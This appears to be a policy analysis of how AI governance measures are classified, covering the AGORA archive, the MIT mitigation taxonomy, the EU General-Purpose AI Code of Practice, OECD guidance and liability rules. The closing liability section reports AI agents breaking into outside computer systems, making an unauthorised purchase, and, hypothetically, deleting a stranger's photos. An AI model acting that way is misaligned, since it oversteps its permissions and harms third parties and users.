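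Legislatures often put AI provisions into laws about something else, which makes classification difficult for AGORA. The archive calls these laws "packages". The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the very long law in which Congress authorises defence spending each year. Annotators divide a package into its AI-related parts, often single sections, and treat each part as a document with its own record.

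This makes the records easier to use, since a section on drone logistics no longer shares its tags with a section on school grants. It also changes the counts considerably. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found 147 entries from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 were parts of defence authorisation acts, and the other 36 came from 19 ordinary laws. Congress passes one defence authorisation act a year, so about 24 laws produced all 147 entries. Defence acts make up three-quarters of the entries, but would make up about a fifth if each law were counted once.

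The most common field of application in this set was "military and public safety". That is a fair description of the provisions, but a reader could easily mistake it for one of the laws. The Emerging Technology Observatory itself calls the entries "147 AI-related laws" in the second part of the analysis.

Splitting also makes entries hard to compare across jurisdictions. The EU AI Act is entirely about AI, so AGORA holds it as one document rather than splitting it as a package. In a count of documents, it has the same weight as a section that orders a pilot project for refuelling aircraft.

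Counting smaller units would help with this. At launch, the archive's tags applied to whole documents. Annotators now divide most documents into segments and tag each one, although some documents still have tags only for the whole text. They also mark segments that have no practical effect, such as tables of contents, and segments unrelated to AI.

Segments also have a drawback, because annotators tag each one without following cross-references or checking definitions elsewhere in the law. For example, they would tag a segment that requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" without checking which events count under the law's definition.

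### Drafting the categories

Researchers can draft categories from the top down or from the bottom up. In framework synthesis, the top-down method, they sort their material into an existing scheme. In thematic synthesis, they read the material first, group similar items and then name the groups. "Best fit" framework synthesis, a method from health research, combines the two. The researcher codes the material against a published framework that suits the subject reasonably well, then develops new themes from whatever does not fit to produce a revised framework.

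Saeri and colleagues followed a similar procedure but started from four of the documents rather than a single published framework. They extracted the mitigations from these four, grouped them by theme and tried several structures. This avoided inheriting one organisation's view of the subject, but it gave the first four documents more influence over the categories than the later nine.

The MIT team describes five candidate structures. The last column of the table below shows where a duty to report serious incidents might have gone in each. These placements are illustrations and do not come from the team.

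| Structure | What it sorts by | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management stage | The step at which an action helps, such as identifying or assessing a risk | Identification, if the reports serve to find new risks |
| AI lifecycle | Design, development, deployment or use | Use |
| Actor | Who designs, carries out, enforces or is affected by the action | The provider that reports, or the regulator that enforces |
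| Risk | The specific risk that the action addresses | Almost every risk |
| Technical or social | Whether the action targets the model or human behaviour | Human behaviour |

The team used a combination of the lifecycle and technical-or-social structures as its first draft because it accommodated the largest proportion of the mitigations. Coverage is a sensible test for sorting mitigations, but it favours a structure that fits the most items over one that helps a particular reader answer a question. A legislator might prefer the actor structure, even if it left more mitigations unclassified, because it shows whom a law would have to bind. The risk structure had a more basic problem, because four of the 13 documents do not connect their mitigations to risks and two do so only implicitly. The team would have had to supply many of the links itself.

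AGORA's tags came from a mixture of borrowing and invention. There were 77 at launch, and the documentation still gives that number. They fall into five groups:

- Risk factors are characteristics of an AI system that make harm more likely, such as bias or poor security. AGORA adapted these tags from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.
- Harms are the consequences that a document is meant to prevent, such as injury or financial loss. These tags build on categories that CSET researchers developed for a database of AI incidents.
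- Governance strategies are the means that a document provides for dealing with AI. This is the largest group.
- Incentives for compliance, a small group, include fines and subsidies.
- Application domains are sectors such as transport or health care. AGORA adapted them from an industry classification, and divided government uses of AI more finely.

The governance strategies are the nearest equivalent to a list of policy measures, but they also have the least outside support of any group. AGORA's leaders developed them during the first several months of annotation, based on the documents they were reading, which were mostly recent US federal law. A strategy common in other countries but rare in US federal law would have been less likely to get its own tag.

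AGORA's codebook lists all the strategy tags. There are at least 32, since the EU AI Act's record has that many. The main kinds are as follows.

| Strategy | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Government study or report | Official work on whether or how to govern AI, or on progress so far | Plans for studying AI and the systems that contain it |
| Government support | Public investment, with narrower tags for research and for the workforce | Grants for teaching AI to school-age military cadets |
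| Evaluation | Assessment of AI systems, including impact and conformity assessments | Regular Coast Guard assessments of uncrewed vessels |
| Governance development | The creation of further rules or guidance | Risk management frameworks |
| Convening | Bringing interested parties together | An event for military departments and private companies |
| Disclosure | Exchange of information between a party that knows an AI system and an outsider | Telling consumers that they are dealing with generative AI |
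| Performance requirements | Concrete demands on AI systems | Not common in the laws Congress has enacted |
| Pilots and testbeds | Trials and facilities for testing | A pilot programme on AI for biotechnology |
| New institutions | New public bodies | An AI Security Center within the National Security Agency |

A binding duty and a suggestion can get the same strategy tag, because these tags record what kind of thing a text provides for and not how strongly. The codebook's definition of evaluation, for example, covers "requiring, encouraging, etc." the assessment of AI systems. Governance development likewise includes both encouraging the creation of new documents and imposing conditions on it.

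A tag's name can also suggest a stricter measure than the text contains. The Emerging Technology Observatory illustrates its impact assessment tag with a provision that requires the Coast Guard to assess uncrewed vessels and satellite tracking for possible use in its own missions. Someone searching the tag for laws that make companies assess their AI's effects on the public would also find this provision.

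The two schemes also differ in whether a measure can have more than one label. The MIT team put each mitigation in one category, so the shares add up to 100%. AGORA's annotators apply every tag that fits. In May 2024, documents had between zero and 43 tags, with a median of eight. AGORA's approach works better for mixed measures, such as a reporting duty that also creates a new agency to receive the reports, but researchers can't use it to work out what share of AI law concerns disclosure.

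### Testing and revising

The MIT team sorted all the mitigations extracted so far into its draft taxonomy and looked at those that didn't fit. The authors gave feedback, changed the taxonomy to make room for the leftovers, and tried the new version on mitigations from another document. They did this three times. They then classified all 831 mitigations, and 815 (98%) fitted.

The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the mitigations in the final count had already influenced the categories, which the team revised to accommodate material that did not fit. A stronger test would be to have outsiders apply the finished taxonomy to new documents. Saeri and colleagues call the taxonomy preliminary and recommend a systematic review with a wider panel of experts.

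The final version has four categories and 23 subcategories. The last column of the table gives the number of source documents, out of 13, in which the team found at least one mitigation of that kind.

| Category | Subcategory | Mitigations | Share | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight (248, 30%) | Board structure and oversight | 35 | 4% | 8 |
| | Risk management | 125 | 15% | 13 |
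| | Conflict of interest protections | 8 | 1% | 3 |
| | Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 1% | 7 |
| | Safety decision frameworks | 31 | 4% | 11 |
| | Environmental impact management | 11 | 1% | 5 |
| | Societal impact assessment | 28 | 3% | 7 |
| Technical and security (101, 12%) | Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 4% | 11 |
| | Model alignment | 9 | 1% | 5 |
| | Model safety engineering | 38 | 5% | 7 |
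| | Content safety controls | 22 | 3% | 6 |
| Operational process (295, 36%) | Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% | 12 |
| | Data governance | 57 | 7% | 7 |
| | Access management | 23 | 3% | 7 |
| | Staged deployment | 8 | 1% | 5 |
| | Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 6% | 9 |
| | Incident response and recovery | 30 | 4% | 9 |
| Transparency and accountability (171, 21%) | System documentation | 37 | 4% | 10 |
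| | Risk disclosure | 44 | 5% | 11 |
| | Incident reporting | 30 | 4% | 11 |
| | Governance disclosure | 24 | 3% | 9 |
| | Third-party system access | 19 | 2% | 7 |
| | User rights and recourse | 19 | 2% | 5 |
| Unclassified (16, 2%) | | 16 | 2% | 8 |

The subcategories under transparency add up to 173, two more than the category total Saeri and colleagues give. The difference is too small to affect the shares.

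The 16 unclassified items came from eight of the documents. Several concern the everyday running of an AI business, such as scalable infrastructure, system integration, lifecycle management and staff training. Others concern strategy and communication, including avoiding hype and testifying to policymakers about catastrophic risks. "Company risk culture" and "safety-first culture" describe an organisation's general condition, which is hard to turn into a specific action. One item, on applying risk controls throughout the lifecycle, covers auditing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and staged release, so it may have been too broad for any one subcategory.

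The most interesting unclassified item for a catalogue of policy measures is "AI governance institutes", a proposal from Casper and colleagues that national governments create institutes to research risks, evaluate systems and collect good practice. It is one of the clearest government measures in the database. A related item, in which companies support outside safety researchers, is also unclassified. AGORA's tag for new institutions would easily cover the first, and its tag for government support would cover the second if a government were paying. The MIT taxonomy probably lacks a place for them because most of its sources are about what companies should do.

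At AGORA, testing continues with every new document. An annotator reads the whole text and decides which tags apply, using a codebook that defines most tags and gives examples and typical keywords for many of them. The annotator considers only text with practical effect, and only what that text states or clearly implies. A second person, the validator, then reviews the document and discusses any disagreements with the annotator. They refer any they can't settle to the project's leaders.

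The same people annotate some documents and validate others, so that one person's habits do not affect a whole part of the archive. The team also keeps a searchable record of past questions, which works rather like precedent, and has checked consistency by having separate pairs tag the same 21 documents. New records appear in the public dataset before this process is complete, so anyone doing statistical work should filter out unvalidated records and unreviewed summaries drafted by a language model.

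Some documents still show gaps in the categories. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* discusses five Utah laws, one of which, SB 271, had no governance-strategy tags at the time. That law extends restrictions on unauthorised AI impersonations of people. It seems to work by prohibiting conduct, which does not fit easily under any of the main strategies, such as disclosure, evaluation or convening. If that is why it had no tags, a count of strategies in state law would miss prohibitions, one of the oldest kinds of legal measure.

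### Why counts do not measure importance

The order of categories in the MIT table, which has testing and risk management at the top, depends on whether one counts mitigations or documents. Data governance has more mitigations than incident reporting (57 versus 30) but appears in fewer documents (seven versus 11).

Counting documents is somewhat safer, because it stops a single long list from dominating, but it still measures only how often people mention something. Model alignment, the attempt to make AI systems follow human values and intentions, has nine mitigations, while system documentation has 37. This is probably because authors can cover alignment in one item but list each kind of document separately, and few experts would conclude that documentation matters four times as much. Familiar measures also get higher counts, because a new proposal starts with a single mention however good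 it is.

AGORA's counts have a similar weakness. A tag applies if its subject comes up anywhere in the operative text, so one sentence counts as much as a detailed set of rules. Hung and colleagues tried to correct for this by measuring depth as well as frequency, using an MIT project's scores for how fully AGORA's documents covered each of 24 kinds of risk. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned it briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it described measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph.

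The correction made a large difference: for nearly every kind of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it reached the top score. A plain count of mentions would have treated all of them as coverage. But even the top score measures detail, not legal effect, and the set includes bills that Congress never passed, so Hung and colleagues describe their results as measuring "documentary attention".

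### Sorting by source of risk or by actor

Two earlier works classified measures by principles that the MIT team tried and set aside. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis et al., 2024), a catalogue meant to help people who write technical standards, links each measure to the sources of risk it addresses. A source is something that gives rise to a danger, such as a model that outsiders can easily retrain for malicious purposes. Readers worried about a particular source can go directly to the measures against it.

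One of their measures addresses that source by having developers design a model so that modifying it for malicious purposes costs too much to be worthwhile. This measure is among the 16 items that did not fit the MIT taxonomy, but a catalogue arranged by source of risk would clearly list it under that source. Incident reporting is harder to place in such a catalogue because it helps a little with many sources and is not specific to any. The catalogue would have to repeat it many times or put it in a general section.

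The MIT team included the 83 measures from Gipiškis and colleagues in its own database and now regards connecting mitigations to risks as a critical next step. It suggests building on the method Gipiškis and colleagues used and linking it to new technical standards. Connecting mitigations to risks would let a regulator see how many measures address each risk, but not whether those measures work. Neither the MIT taxonomy nor its database assesses effectiveness or cost.

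The other earlier work is *Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review. Its first part describes the problem, including how advanced AI might develop and the conditions under which organisations build and deploy it. The review then sorts proposals by the actors who could influence AI and the levers, or means of influence, available to each. For example, a legislature can make incident reports compulsory, a standards body can define their format, and a group of developers can agree to share them without waiting for either.

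This principle suits someone who wants to know what their own organisation could do. It also leaves room for measures that a list of laws would omit, such as the agreement among developers. But one idea appears under several actors, which makes a count of ideas almost meaningless. The review predates both MIT's taxonomy and AGORA, so its arrangement is now more useful than its particular proposals.

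Later projects have applied the same principle to much larger collections. AGORA adopted a simple form of it early on, with one column for documents that mainly govern the government itself and another for those that mainly govern everyone else. The documentation labels the second column "Primarily applies to the public sector" but defines it as covering the private sector and civil society, so the definition is the better guide. Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty jurisdictions goes further by linking every instrument to the body that issued or administers it.

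The most detailed version is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which uses language models to identify who proposes the rules in each AGORA document, who must comply with them, who enforces them and who monitors how well they work. The project has also sorted the documents by risk, sector, lifecycle stage, legislative status and type of AI system, according to CSET. This is possible because a database can hold several classifications of the same document, whereas the MIT taxonomy needed one main arrangement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that coverage patterns in the map reflect the priorities of AGORA's mostly American, English-language collection.

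## How are duties to disclose information and manage risk classified?

Catalogues usually have one heading for transparency and another for risk management, and both are broad. In the MIT taxonomy by Saeri and colleagues, the two together cover more than a third of the entries. They also overlap, because much of what regulators want companies to disclose is how those companies manage risk.

### The parts of a disclosure duty

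A disclosure duty specifies who must disclose what, to whom and when. Changing only the recipient creates a quite different policy. Suppose a provider tests a new model and finds that it can help people break into computer networks. The provider could tell a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could ask for a delay. It could tell the firms that build products on the model, so that they can add their own filters. Or it could publish the finding, which would let outside researchers check it but might also attract hackers.

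Duties also vary in timing. They can apply at a fixed point such as release, at regular intervals, after an event or only on request. Unlike a duty to report, a duty to answer requests requires no disclosure until someone asks.

The MIT taxonomy divides transparency into six subcategories, mainly by what the company shares. The other parts in the table below are based on the definitions and examples that Saeri and colleagues give, but the last column is largely interpretation.

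| Subcategory | What | Who tells whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| System documentation | Technical descriptions, computing power, test results, intended uses | Provider to people who evaluate or govern the system | At release and after updates |
| Risk disclosure | Risk assessments, plans for reducing risk, large training runs | Provider to government, the public or affected people | During training or before release |
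| Incident reporting | Safety incidents, security breaches, near misses, known threats | Company to authorities, incident databases or other companies | After the event |
| Governance disclosure | Safety strategies, decision rules, public commitments | Company to government or the public | When the company adopts or changes them |
| Third-party system access | The model itself | Provider to vetted researchers, testers or government | Before or after release |
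| User rights and recourse | Notice that AI is in use, explanations, complaints, appeals | Company to user, and user to company | During use or after a decision |

Two of the subcategories, researcher access and user recourse, are only partly about disclosure. A provider that gives researchers access to a model lets them discover things the provider may not know itself. In user recourse, users give some of the information to the company, and people harmed by an AI system may also receive a remedy.

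The label "transparency" can also cover policies with little in common. Under risk disclosure, for example, the MIT taxonomy includes both reporting a large training run to government and publishing a summary of a risk assessment. Officials can use the report to prepare for a powerful model that may be coming, possibly months before anyone knows what it can do, while anyone can read the summary to learn what the provider found. A country that required only the report would look the same in a count of risk disclosure laws as one that required only the summary.

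The word "transparency" also means different things in different documents. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026) begins its definition with making people aware that a prediction, decision or conversation involves AI. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is mostly about technical documentation for regulators and for downstream providers, the firms that build a model into their own AI systems. A customer using a bank's chatbot would benefit from the OECD's kind of transparency and probably not from the documentation, while the reverse would be true for the firm that built the chatbot.

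The OECD distinguishes transparency from explainability and traceability. Explainability means that people can understand how a system reached an outcome well enough to challenge it. A system simple enough to explain may be less accurate. Traceability means that the developer records where data, code and processes came from, so that an auditor can later reconstruct what happened. A company could have excellent traceability without telling the public anything. A catalogue that puts all three under one heading can't show which of them a country requires.

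### One model from planning to use

The risk management measures described here come from the MIT taxonomy, the OECD's guidance and the EU's code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security rules for providers of models with systemic risk.

During planning, the provider decides which risks to look for and how much risk it will accept. Under the Code, it defines "risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. The OECD wants the provider to consult workers and other people the system may affect, and to make senior managers responsible for the process. The MIT taxonomy would divide these measures among risk management, safety decision frameworks, societal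 impact assessment and board oversight.

During training, the provider filters harmful material out of the data and protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. It also runs quick, often automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing. In MIT's terms, these three measures are data governance, security and testing. The OECD suggests that a developer who isn't confident of training a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one first.

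Before release, the provider carries out its most thorough evaluation, which can include red-teaming and studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. The provider then decides whether to release the model. It can also release the model in stages, for instance by admitting only vetted users at first. The MIT taxonomy has a separate subcategory for staged release.

Once people are using the model, the provider collects feedback, watches for misuse and investigates incidents. The provider may have to restrict or withdraw the model if the risk becomes unacceptable. The OECD also includes plans for retiring old systems safely. MIT's headings for this stage include post-deployment monitoring, access management and incident response.

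Some measures span several lifecycle stages, so they have no single place in a catalogue arranged by stage. Under the Code, security measures continue until the provider deletes the weights or makes them public. Incident reporting depends on records that the provider starts keeping before anything goes wrong because, as Samwald and colleagues point out, information about the causes of an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices the harm.

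### What does "risk management" mean?

All 13 documents behind the MIT taxonomy refer to risk management, which accounts for 125 of the 831 entries, but Saeri and colleagues found that the documents use the term inconsistently.

Only some of the documents define risk management. The definitions usually include identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. NIST also emphasises governance, meaning the rules and culture that support these activities. One control framework in the sample, by Eisenberg and colleagues, emphasises monitoring a system after deployment. One company with a committee and a policy, and another with engineers watching a live system, could therefore both say that they practise risk management.

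Experts aren't always sure of the meaning either. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, another of MIT's sources, "enterprise risk management" received more "I don't know" answers than any other practice, at 26%. Schuett and colleagues concluded that many respondents didn't know what it was. Saeri and colleagues suggest that AI risk management is an emerging concept without settled boundaries.

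Risk management is also hard to separate from other subcategories because many of them are steps in it. A provider needs some kind of test to evaluate a risk, and monitoring to tell whether a safeguard works. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their risk management subcategory overlaps with testing and auditing, safety decision frameworks, post-deployment monitoring and risk disclosure. Adding those four raises the total from 125 entries to 377, or 45% of the database. Some of these entries wouldn't count as risk management even on a generous definition, so 45% is an upper limit. But the share clearly depends on how broadly one defines risk management.

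The overlap matters more to legislators than to companies, which have to do all of these things anyway. A legislator who reads that a country "requires risk management" may want to know whether companies there must test their models or only write down a procedure for considering risk.

### The EU Code as a worked case

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines both kinds of duty. According to the European Commission, its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

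The transparency chapter has a single commitment, to document the model, with three measures under it. A provider must have the documentation ready by the time it puts a model on the market. It must keep the documentation up to date, retain old versions until ten years after the model's release, and protect these records from unintended changes. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they meet the AI Act's conditions, unless the model has systemic risk.

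The Code's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities or downstream providers. This scheme is close to the grid above and more precise than most catalogues. Downstream providers should receive their items without asking. If they request further information that they need to understand the model or comply with the law, the model's provider normally has 14 days to answer. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only after the AI Office makes a request, and it must state the request's legal basis and purpose.

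This chapter gives the public very little information, though someone who found it in a catalogue under "transparency" could easily expect more. The European Union's text requires signatories to publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information, but only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation itself. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the content used for training.

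The safety and security chapter is much longer, with ten commitments. Its core is a process that the provider has to complete before it puts a model on the market, and again if circumstances change enough to undermine the result:

1. Identify the systemic risks, and write scenarios for how each could cause harm.
2. Analyse each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out the routes to harm and estimating probability and severity.
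3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do.
4. If they are not acceptable, add safeguards and start again.

The provider may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It writes the criteria itself, and its risk estimates can be as loose as "moderate" or as exact as a range of percentages, but it has to justify these choices to the AI Office. Two providers could therefore follow the process faithfully and still reach different decisions about very similar models.

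The table below sorts the ten commitments. The labels in the last column are an interpretation and do not come from the Code.

| Commitment | What the provider does | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety and security framework | Writes down its process, follows it, reviews it at least yearly and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy | Both |
| 2. Risk identification | Lists systemic risks and develops scenarios | Risk management |
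| 3. Risk analysis | Tests the model, estimates risks, monitors use and gives outside evaluators access | Both |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Sets criteria and decides whether to proceed | Risk management |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Adds safeguards such as data filtering, refusals or staged access | Risk management |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protects the model from theft and unauthorised release | Risk management |
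| 7. Model reports | Explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable | Both |
| 8. Responsibility | Assigns duties and resources, and promotes a healthy risk culture | Risk management |
| 9. Serious incidents | Tracks, investigates and reports incidents | Both |
| 10. Documentation and transparency | Keeps further records for the AI Office and publishes some summaries | Disclosure |

Only one of the ten duties is purely about disclosure, and four cover both disclosure and risk management. A catalogue that allows one category per entry, as the MIT taxonomy does, would have to put each of those four under a single heading or split it into separate entries.

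Risk analysis is among the four because Samwald and colleagues require providers to give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing reference model. Evaluators get the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, if there is any. This access is meant to help find risks, but the MIT taxonomy would probably file the measure under third-party system access, which is a kind of transparency.

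The model report is mainly disclosure, but it also requires the provider to reconsider the risks. The provider has to state the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, it must update the report and repeat the full assessment. For its most capable models, it usually has to send an updated report at least every six months. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view of the results, which it couldn't do from a score alone.

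The public again receives little information. Providers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

For serious incidents, the Code gives detailed answers on recipients and timing. The provider reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the initial report runs from the day it learns that its model was involved:

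| Kind of incident | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

Updates on an unresolved incident are due at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved. The deadlines probably depend on how fast harm can spread, since a breach has a shorter deadline than a death.

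A near miss does not trigger an incident report by itself, but it can require the provider to review its framework or update its model report. If an actual incident follows, the provider has to include in its incident report any related pattern of near misses it has detected. A yes-or-no column for "near-miss reporting" would not show that near misses are part of risk management from the start but become part of incident reporting only after an incident.

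The number of mitigations counted in the Code also depends heavily on the unit used. MIT extracted 16 mitigations from the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The safety and security chapter of the final Code has ten commitments and 32 separate measures. In a new edition of the database, the count could therefore fall to ten or rise to 32, depending on whether the team counted commitments or measures. The OECD's record of the Code confusingly mentions "key performance indicators" for each obligation, but the safety and security chapter has none.

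### The OECD's due diligence guidance

The OECD released its guidance at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a notice from the Australian office that promotes the OECD's standards for business. The guidance is voluntary and covers many more companies than the EU Code. It addresses companies that develop and operate AI systems, companies in any industry that use them, and suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and capital.

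"Due diligence" here means finding and dealing with harm that a company causes or is connected to. The OECD divides it into six steps, which a company is supposed to repeat and carry out in parallel. The table's comparison with the Code is an interpretation.

| OECD step | Closest part of the EU Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|
| 1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management | Framework; allocation of responsibility |
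| 2. Identify and assess harm | Risk identification and analysis |
| 3. Stop, prevent or reduce harm | Risk acceptance; safety and security mitigations |
| 4. Track results | Monitoring after release; incident tracking; framework reviews |
| 5. Communicate | Model reports; incident reports; published summaries |
| 6. Provide or cooperate in remedies | None |

The first four steps are mostly risk management and the fifth is disclosure. Remedy is separate from both, and means that a company that has caused harm should try to restore the affected people to the position they would otherwise have been in, through compensation, medical care, an apology or other means. Under the Code, providers take corrective measures after an incident but do not commit to compensating the victims.

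What a company should do also depends on how it is involved in the harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help to remedy it. If its only link to the harm is a business partner, it should use its influence on that partner. The OECD gives the example of a company that sells software for monitoring workers. If the company sells the software to a firm with a record of illegal union busting, it contributes to the harm that follows. If a university buys the same software for research and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller doesn't contribute, because it had no good reason to expect this. Most catalogues record the type of company that has a duty, but a duty that changes with the customer would be hard to record in them.

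Each step in the guidance has a table, in effect a small catalogue, of related provisions in other frameworks. The OECD lists the AI Act's incident-reporting rule for general-purpose models under both tracking and communication, which seems right, since the rule makes a company keep records and pass them on. The table for the first step has 18 frameworks, but the one for remedy has only seven and omits both the AI Act and NIST's framework. The gap may be slightly smaller than this suggests, because the table for the third step includes "Access to Remedies" from the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's impact on human rights, yet the remedy table omits that method. The OECD also warns that its tables do not show equivalence, because the provisions differ in scope.

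OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, took part in the consultations and was disappointed with the result. It has three main criticisms:

- The guidance does not list and illustrate the wide range of harm that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society.
- It does not draw attention to governments as users of AI, and as possible abusers of it under repressive regimes.
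- It implies that other AI laws and standards have gaps, especially on remedy and on consulting affected people, but does not spell them out.

The OECD guidance already addresses the first criticism by explaining that it leaves out a full list of risks so that it will not go out of date. That aim is reasonable, but without the list the guidance is less helpful to a company that doesn't already know about a risk. The criticism about governments is partly right. The guidance names law enforcement and intelligence agencies among possible users and warns against helping to repress peaceful protest, but these are brief remarks in a long document. On the last point, the OECD does state that existing frameworks cover consultation and remedy less thoroughly, but readers have to work out from the tables which frameworks it means.

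OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful because it applies all six steps to AI and covers matters that many parallel laws and standards leave out. It also hopes to influence the online material that will apply the guidance to particular risks and users. AusNCP gave mid-2026 as the planned launch date for the OECD's online tool.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through what they called the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD then built a reporting framework, which opened in February 2025, so that companies could explain publicly how they follow the code. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* lists the seven areas that a report covers:

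1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
2. how it manages risks and secures its information
3. what it reports publicly about its systems
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents
5. how it labels AI-generated content or shows where content came from
6. what it invests in safety research
7. how its work serves wider human and global interests

The Hiroshima framework is a disclosure measure, but most of what companies disclose under it is their risk management. They describe their practices in general, whereas the EU's model report covers a particular model and includes supporting evidence. Anyone can read a Hiroshima report, while the full model report goes to the AI Office. The framework puts incidents under governance, but the MIT taxonomy puts incident reporting under transparency.

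Nineteen organisations submitted reports between February and April 2025. They included large technology firms and small research or advisory bodies, from countries such as Japan, the United States, Germany and Israel. All described several layers of protection, such as technical safeguards combined with monitoring. Larger companies tended to focus on broad risks such as social bias and large-scale misuse, while smaller ones tended to focus on risks in their own sector. A growing number of organisations used AI tools to test other AI systems.

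Companies' disclosure practices depended heavily on who their customers were. Those serving consumers often published detailed descriptions of their models, while those selling to other businesses often shared this information privately. Information about training data was inconsistent. Many organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only a few large companies had made much progress with technical methods such as watermarks.

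The OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. This is a strong conclusion to draw from companies' voluntary reports about themselves. The reports are better evidence of what developers consider good practice, or want others to think they consider good practice. They can also show which practices even companies that chose to report do not mention.

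The reports are also hard to compare. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that they varied widely, partly because the reporting tool had little structure. Participants asked for clearer guidance and drop-down menus. Fixed answers would make the reports easier to classify but would probably remove some useful detail. Hersey also saw signs that EU legislation was shaping how companies govern AI, so similar answers in different reports may come from a shared legal duty.

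Participation has grown slowly. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed submissions from 20 organisations, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process* page counted 25 with published reports as of 4 May 2026. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says the earlier analysis covered 25 reports, which is probably a mix-up with the later total.

Version 2.0 of the framework is open to deployers as well as developers, and the OECD has simplified the process, partly to help smaller firms. Reports received by 1 September 2026 will go into the next analysis. A wider group of companies should give a better picture of ordinary practice, but the results will be hard to compare with the first round because the questions and the kinds of organisation answering them will have changed.

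## Where do liability rules and safety research funding fit?

Liability rules and public funding for safety research are both among the OECD's ten priorities, but they are hard to place in catalogues that sort measures by what companies do. Neither tells a developer what to do, whereas a reporting duty specifies an act and a deadline. Liability rules determine who pays after something has gone wrong, and each company decides how much care to take in light of that risk. Courts apply the rules case by case, and insurers spread the cost. Research funding is government spending, and it reduces risk only if someone uses the findings.

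### One harm under six kinds of rule

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have already broken into other people's computers. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several cases from testing, including Google Gemini's hacking of three companies and four cases in which Anthropic's models got into real outside systems.

A milder, hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. A shop uses an agent to compare suppliers' prices. The agent's seller built it on another company's general-purpose model. While looking for a price list, the agent gets into a stranger's home server and deletes her family photographs. A data recovery firm charges her €3,000 to restore them. She has no contract with the shop, the agent's seller or the model's provider.

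Under fault-based liability, she has to prove that one of these firms failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused her loss. She might argue that the model's provider skipped a test that a careful company would have run, or that the shop gave the agent too much access. But the firms hold the logs and test results she would need. *Let's think about lowering the burden of proof for liability*, a forum post, argues more generally that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI may shield developers from such claims.

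There may also be no fault to find, since agents can evidently do harm even when their makers have not been grossly careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against that kind of purchase.

Under strict liability, the owner of the photographs has to prove that the agent deleted them, but not that anyone was careless. Legislators therefore have to decide in advance who pays, and the choice is hard because that party is liable even if it was careful. Making the shop pay leaves a small business with a risk that it can do little to reduce, while making the model's provider pay holds it liable for agents whose tools and permissions other firms chose.

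Product liability is usually a form of strict liability in which the claimant has to prove a defect. An agent that breaks into a server is fairly clearly defective. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations is a harder case, since no chatbot is perfect. Product liability also applies only if software counts as a product. Haykel reports that US jurisdictions have typically treated standalone code as a service, though this may be starting to change.

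Requiring insurance makes it more likely that the liable firm can pay, though it doesn't settle who is liable. It also gives insurers a reason to charge more for risky agents or to require tests, if they have enough information to tell which agents are risky. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each agent to a legally responsible person and keeping a record of its actions, partly so that insurers can price the risk. Under the same proposal, companies that do business with each other could agree in advance how to divide losses and how much to pay, but this wouldn't help the owner of the photographs, who isn't party to any such agreement.

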